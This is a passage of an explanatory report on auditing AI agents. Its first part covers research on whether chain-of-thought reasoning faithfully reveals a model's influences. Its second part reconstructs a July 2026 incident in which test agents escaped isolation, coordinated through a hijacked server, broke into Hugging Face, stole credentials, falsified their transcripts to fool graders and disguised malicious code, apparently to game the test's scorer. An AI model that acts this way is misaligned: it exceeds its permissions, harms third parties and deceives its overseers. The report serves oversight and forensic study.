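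Neither right covers the Pool B transfer, because it was not a decision about a person and is not among the listed uses. The treasury's owner would have to write a duty to explain into its contract with the operator. The contract could require the operator to save the planner's full input and let an outside auditor rerun the choice.

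## What stays unknown when the model's reasoning is opaque

Reruns can show which inputs usually change the planner's choice, and a cryptographic proof can show that the planner computed one run correctly. Neither establishes why the planner chose Pool B at 14:02 on 3 June. The proof cannot, because it covers only the arithmetic on the numbers, not what they represent.

Suppose a much simpler planner rates each pool with the formula 3a + 2b and picks the one with the higher total. For Pool B, a is 4 and b is 1, giving a total of 14. A proof can establish that the sum is right and that 3 and 2 are the committed weights. It can't establish whether the planner favoured yield or safety, because that depends on what a and b mean. The designers of a small risk model can document the meaning of each input. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because training sets its billions of weights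 automatically and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer have no labels. A planner that seeks high returns and a planner that avoids risk could both pick Pool B, each with a valid proof.

The proof would also cover any reasoning the planner wrote down, since that text is part of its output. It would show that the model produced those sentences, but they could still be false.

### What reasoning text can show

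Many language models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it may have to write down partial results and read them back. An auditor can then follow some of the steps that led to the answer. On an easy problem, the model can reach the answer before it writes anything, and the text that follows may only justify it. Comparing two pools by risk and yield is probably easy enough for this to happen.

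*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which reasoning text can misrepresent the model's computation. The model may justify an answer it already had. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or its exact choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

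Researchers look for these faults by changing the reasoning text and watching the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this with an assistant of 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the four tests:

- Ask for the answer without the reasoning. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
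- Insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it may not depend on that step.
- Rephrase the text. If the answer changes although the meaning has not, the exact wording mattered.
- Replace the text with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the words were unnecessary, though the extra computation may have helped.

The results varied considerably from task to task, so an auditor can't apply a general figure for a model to a particular payment. With access to the planner, the auditor could run the first test on the Pool B decision itself. If the planner picked Pool B just as often without reasoning, its reasoning text would be poor evidence of how it decided.

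### Planting a hint and looking for it

The most common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question and checks whether the reasoning text mentions it when the answer changes. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a longer explanation is not evidence of honesty. When further training taught a model to exploit hints, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

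Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to that answer. Models switched in 10,276 of the runs with the five kinds of hint that add text, or about a third. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

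| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Times it changed the answer | Reasoning text acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

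Faithfulness averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Models mentioned rule-breaking hints more often than social pressure. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds for agents, their reasoning text may be least informative about influences that look harmless, such as an attractive yield.

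These percentages depend heavily on the test method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, while *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosting service may have updated the model. Results also vary with the judge, even for identical text. Young's second method accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other models. This raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, presumably because the second method counted any mention of the professor, while Claude was asked to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Young did not check either method against human judgements.

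Multiple-choice questions add another source of error. With four options, a model that changes its first answer for a reason unrelated to the hint may pick the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Even a perfect version of the test would measure only whether the model mentions an influence that the experimenter planted, so it can't reveal influences that nobody thought to look for.

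Young's comparison of the reasoning text with the final answer may matter most for an audit. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but an answer may also leave out the hint because nobody asked for an explanation. Either way, an agent's message to its user tends to omit influences that its reasoning text mentions. The sentence about Pool A was such a message, so an auditor who has only that sentence lacks the more informative text.

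### When the influence comes through a tool

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes on 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The same background material, revealing the user's political leaning, appears either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. The study checks whether the answer follows that leaning and whether the reasoning text records a decision to tailor the answer to it.

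If F is the share of all answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, then F × (1 − V) is the share of all answers that follow the preference without a record of the decision. For example, if F is 50% and V is 60%, that share is 20%.

For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the material came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Answers that followed the preference with no record of the decision were 3 to 21 points more common. The reasoning recorded the decision even less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary.

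An operator cannot reliably fix this with an extra instruction. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the difference in unrecorded answers shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of those seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about what the user had told them.

The study used opinion questions, and the experimenters wrote the tool calls in advance, so its percentages may not apply to payments. Its main comparison still matters for the treasury, because the planner would have read Pool B's advertised yield on a web page or in a tool's reply. Reasoning text that didn't mention the yield would be weak evidence that the yield had no influence.

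### Newer models reveal less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's *monitorability* is lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can detect relevant behaviour from the reasoning text. It differs from faithfulness because every sentence can be accurate while the text omits the important point. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

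OpenAI also reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a model whose reasoning is harder to read does not necessarily behave worse. But an auditor investigating one of Astra's actions has less evidence to examine.

Davies and Bearman report that the range of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning has grown greatly. They mention press reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which repeats part of its internal computation before writing the next token, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in its more powerful models.

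These are the developers' own results, and each company defines and measures the problem differently. An auditor can therefore track a trend across one company's successive models, but can't use the figures to compare how reliable different companies' reasoning text is.

### Reasoning that outsiders never receive

An auditor may not get the original reasoning text. Davies and Bearman say developers have reason to withhold it because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. In a review of disclosures up to mid-October 2026, they rated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as only partly open about raw reasoning and model design. A developer can receive this rating for supplying summaries instead of the full text.

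Some outsiders do get access:

- METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received raw reasoning from the developers in its pilot risk assessment, under agreed terms.
- Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific safety check.
- Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of a model's design with outside evaluators if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such details could leak.
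- OpenAI published excerpts of its agents' reasoning in a report on one case of misconduct, with "plain-language interpretations" beside them, presumably because the originals were hard to follow.

These arrangements are for safety evaluations, not payment disputes. Davies and Bearman want developers to give access to evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but even then an auditor hired by a depositor in Pool B might not qualify. If the treasury rented its planner from a provider that supplies only summaries, the operator could not hand over the original text. A summary can omit an important phrase, and the auditor would have no original to compare it with. An operator who runs an open-weight planner can save the full text, which is a good reason to choose such a model for payments that people may later dispute.

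### Reading the model's internal values

Researchers can also look past the text to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise a piece of information in those numbers. To build a probe for high yields, a researcher would record the planner's activations on many texts, some that describe a high yield and some that don't, then train the probe on part of this data and test it on the rest. Young refers to earlier research that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that the reasoning text lacked. This suggests that activations could reveal gaps that a careful reader would miss.

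If the probe works on new texts, the information is present in the model, but the model may not have used it. Pool B's yield was part of the planner's input, so a good probe would probably detect it even if the planner had chosen by risk alone. To test whether the yield influenced the choice, the researcher has to change the activations. If weakening the yield signal moves the planner to Pool A but random changes of the same size do not, the signal probably affects the choice.

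Altering activations resembles swapping the yields in the input, but it acts on the computation itself and could show where in the model the yield has its effect. However, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, and altered activations may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. For the Pool B transfer, swapping the inputs takes less work and is easier to explain to a court. Probes would add most if researchers could not change the yield and the risk scores separately in the input.

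Access is again the main obstacle. An auditor with the saved text can recompute the activations of an open-weight planner, but only the provider can do this for a closed model. Activations reveal far more about a model than an outline of its design does, so a company that worries about leaking the outline is unlikely to share activations to help audit a single payment.

### How much weight reasoning text can bear

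Davies and Bearman consider reasoning text one of the most valuable means of overseeing advanced AI and want developers to preserve it. The text can be useful without describing the computation perfectly, as long as it contains signs of misconduct often enough. OpenAI believes that a monitor reading its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 if one had been running.

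The argument for relying only on actions and effects is that a party's account of its own conduct can't confirm itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their Flight Recorder, and Dai and colleagues classify everything the agent wrote about its run as narration, which corroborates nothing. OpenAI also concludes from the Astra results that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

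Gema and colleagues tested how much a model's reasoning text helps a monitor detect answers tailored to a user's preference. They measured the chance that the monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, would rate a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one, where guessing would score 50%. With the reasoning text, it scored between 71% and 73%. Compared with seeing only the conversation and the answer, the text raised the score by one to two percentage points when the preference came from the user and gave no clear benefit when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points in every condition. These gains are small, but tailoring an answer to someone's politics is usually visible in the answer itself. Reasoning text could add more where the action looks the same whatever the motive, as a payment does.

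Omissions from the reasoning text are harder to interpret than its contents. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the yield influenced the planner, then finds no mention of it in the reasoning. Let a be the share of influenced choices in which the text mentions the influence, and assume the text never reports an influence that didn't exist. The probability that the yield played a part is then (1 − a)/(2 − a). If a is 25%, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's test, the probability falls only to 43%. It falls to 23% if a is 70%, and to 9% if a is 90%. Anthropic's rate comes from exam questions and can't simply be applied to payments, but the calculation shows why auditors should rarely clear an agent just because its reasoning doesn't mention an influence.

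When a model's written reasoning mentions an influence, the auditor can rerun the decision with that factor changed and should base the verdict on the result. If auditors based verdicts on the written reasoning, developers and operators would have a reason to make it look harmless. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in the reasoning during training may teach a model to hide its bad intentions while still acting on them.

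### Findings of intent

This uncertainty doesn't affect the findings that the Pool B transfer took place and that it broke Policy T-4. Those findings are based on the blockchain, the risk service's log and the agreed rule about the highest score, not on how the planner chose the pool.

Records can't always show the planner's purpose. In the constructed case, the risk service returned 0.34 for Pool B at 13:58 and 0.27 in response to a later request. The planner may have made the second request to get newer data before a large payment, or to look for a better score because 0.34 was above the limit of 0.30. T-4 did not require new data, since the data from 13:55 would have been recent enough until 14:05, but it's sensible to check again before sending $48,000. Both purposes would leave the same two requests and the same payment, so no decision rule could distinguish them from the records.

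More records could narrow the possibilities. If the provider's stored calls show that the planner never received the 0.34, the planner can't have been trying to improve on it, although the harness may have been. If the planner did receive it, the auditor could rerun that step several times with a low first score instead. If the planner requests another score just as often, it is probably refreshing its data routinely. If it does so only after a score above 0.30, it appears to be reacting to the limit, but it might also be double-checking a surprisingly bad result, as a careful analyst might. The reruns would show only how the planner tends to behave.

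An auditor has a better chance of establishing what the people involved intended, because evidence of that can often be understood without interpreting the model's computation. An instruction in the planner's prompt to repeat the request until the score passes would be direct evidence of its writer's intent, and so would a message between employees about removing high scores from the log.

A policy for agents should therefore avoid conditions such as "in good faith" and use ones that can be checked against records. For example, it could allow only one request per pool in ten minutes, or count the highest score, as the parties did here.

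## Reconstructing a real incident from agents' logs: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to work out from logs what the agents had done and why. Nobody had agreed beforehand on a claim, a set of records or a decision rule, so the investigators had to use whatever records had survived.

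The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. In each task, an agent has to obtain a "flag", a secret string that proves it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages.

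The three main accounts come from Hugging Face, the victim, OpenAI, the developer, and METR, the non-profit evaluator. METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' conduct. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Which records survived

| Record | Writer | What was missing |
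|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Which model was behind the actions |
| Logs on an outside machine that the agents used | The agents' side | Some encrypted content |
| Message board | The agents, on OpenAI's server | Messages from before 6 July, and those sent by other routes |
| Agents' transcripts, including their reasoning | OpenAI's harness | Times of single actions, cut-off endings and stretches lost when a machine reset |

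There is a gap before 6 July because OpenAI replaced the server after agents had taken control of it, and the replacement erased the board. OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage. But the outside investigators saw no board messages from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from before the replacement, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step fell in that period.

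The copy of the new board dates from 20 July, a week after agents gained administrator access to the new server as well. They could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to do so but no successful ones, and consider major changes unlikely.

Some agents also falsified their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. They developed ways to make a tool call return a false result or run a different command from the one shown. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contain such entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The harness had recorded exactly what it received, so a hash chain over its log would still have passed verification.

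All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. No one can be certain whether any agent also erased an earlier entry, because a successful erasure could have removed its own evidence. The investigators found many attempts but no sign of success.

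### How the counts fit together

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. These figures come from different records and use different units.

The copy of the board contained 1.2 million entries with the prefix that agents used for messages. Most were fragments of files, since agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. The reassembled entries make up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some that the investigators could not classify. The figure of 700 agents comes from a language model's search of the transcripts, so it depends on what the model counted as taking part. Some of those agents may have joined only briefly.

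*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline. The company recovered the timeline's 17,600 actions from the logs on the outside machine, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and compared them with its own platform logs. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. According to Dubach, who summarises the same timeline, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, so the 4,914 "attacker actions" (28%) dated 9 and 10 July preceded the break-in.

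The records are more useful for comparing the course of events than for estimating how much each agent did. Hugging Face's count of actions peaks on 11 July, with 44% of the total, and traffic on the message board peaks on the same day. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, so the average of 25 actions per agent (17,600 actions by 700 agents) means little.

### Building a timeline

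The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example after checking the date on its computer. They evenly spaced the actions between two such moments. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that the researchers could check the method.

The results agree closely with OpenAI's table of events. The investigators put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and the first command on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI gives 09:41 and 16:07. However, both timelines rest on OpenAI's records, so they could share an error.

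Hugging Face's timeline offers a more independent check, and it differs from OpenAI's account. Dubach reports that the timeline shows an agent running a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed control of this kind to 11:34. The companies may mean different machines, or OpenAI's records may lack the earlier commands. An auditor would need to compare the underlying entries to find out.

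### Nine days to attribution

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an earlier message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym and the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds its package server compromised, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
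| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

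The alert on 19 July concerned different activity. While following it up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the breach. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this exchange.

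Attribution therefore took nine days from the break-in and four from the public disclosure. Hugging Face needed outside information to identify the source, but OpenAI's own records already contained the answer. An agent had posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the next afternoon about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

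The delay was longer in another case. OpenAI did not learn until August that a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier. Even when a log is complete, accountability is delayed if nobody reads it.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. They could request data but not retrieve it directly, and they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

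METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credits. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so their report does not independently check OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed.

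Their access improved because they measured how many transcripts were missing. By the end of the first visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

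OpenAI then ran a simple search for the board's address and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable agent behind six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. With one miss in 100, the agents' true share could be as low as about 95%, so "well over 95%" is slightly too confident.

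This completeness test would miss any agent that read the board but never posted, or that communicated only by other routes. The investigators searched the transcripts for such routes and found several, but these seemed to carry only a small share of the communication.

### Using language models to read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At only one million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need more than thirty years to get through all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, in three stages:

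1. The model went through every transcript in sections and looked for one type of behaviour, such as tampering or deceiving humans. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve of these searches.
2. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote a summary.
3. The investigators read selected messages and excerpts in the original.

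The summaries alone exceeded a thousand pages, so the humans could check only a small part. Some of the errors they caught were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results. The later search for tampering found 96 transcripts but overlooked the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is a minimum.

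The model was also too lenient. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they could not rule out that it had. Language models often fail to notice altered logs even when they have no such connection to the agents, so a model from another developer should have read at least a sample of the logs.

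Hugging Face used another developer's model, though it hadn't planned to. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of days, but its disclosure gives no error rate. The METR team encountered similar filters until OpenAI switched them off.

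### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The two reports of 26 August give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked.

They explain that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Many also considered their task impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model has solved. The agents were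 wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

The investigators also had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. The model could assign more than one motive to each agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
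|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and warn that the two categories often overlap. An agent might want another attempt's record for its solution or for clues about how the scorer had judged it. The private test data that agents downloaded from Hugging Face would serve either purpose.

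The table also describes agents that joined an attack already under way. The search for credentials began earlier, when the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's test runs and thought it might be useful. An agent that later coordinated much of the attack hoped to find logs from earlier attempts at its task, and reasoned that even failed ones could contain something new. Neither had a precise plan. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may also explain some of the behaviour.

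The scorer explanation seems better for most of the agents, mainly because they already had the flags. But this is a judgement about a group, and it rests partly on reasoning text that may leave out what drove a choice. Researchers could test it by rerunning the task, telling half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, and seeing whether those agents still look for a way into other companies' systems. Nobody has reported such a test, but OpenAI has kept the main model in restricted storage and could still run one in a sealed environment.

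### Preparing for the next investigation

Most of the gaps in these records would have been easy to prevent. A harness can record the time of each action and immediately copy each entry to a machine that the agents cannot reach, so that neither a reset nor an intruder can erase it. Before staff rebuild a compromised server, they should save a copy for outside investigators. They should also save the model version, since investigators may need to rerun it to study why the agents acted as they did.

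Companies could also compare evidence sooner if the victim of a breach sent AI developers the hashes of its stolen credentials. Each developer could search its agents' logs for a match, and nobody could guess the credentials from the hashes because credentials are long and random. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agents on 16 July, but only if someone there had run the search, so each developer should make a named person responsible for answering such requests. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

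For long trails, an auditor should have a capable model ready that runs on the auditor's own machines and comes from a different developer than the agents under investigation. The auditor can first test the model by planting known violations in copies of the logs and counting how many it finds. Without such a test, a search that finds no deception could mean either that there was none or that the model missed it.
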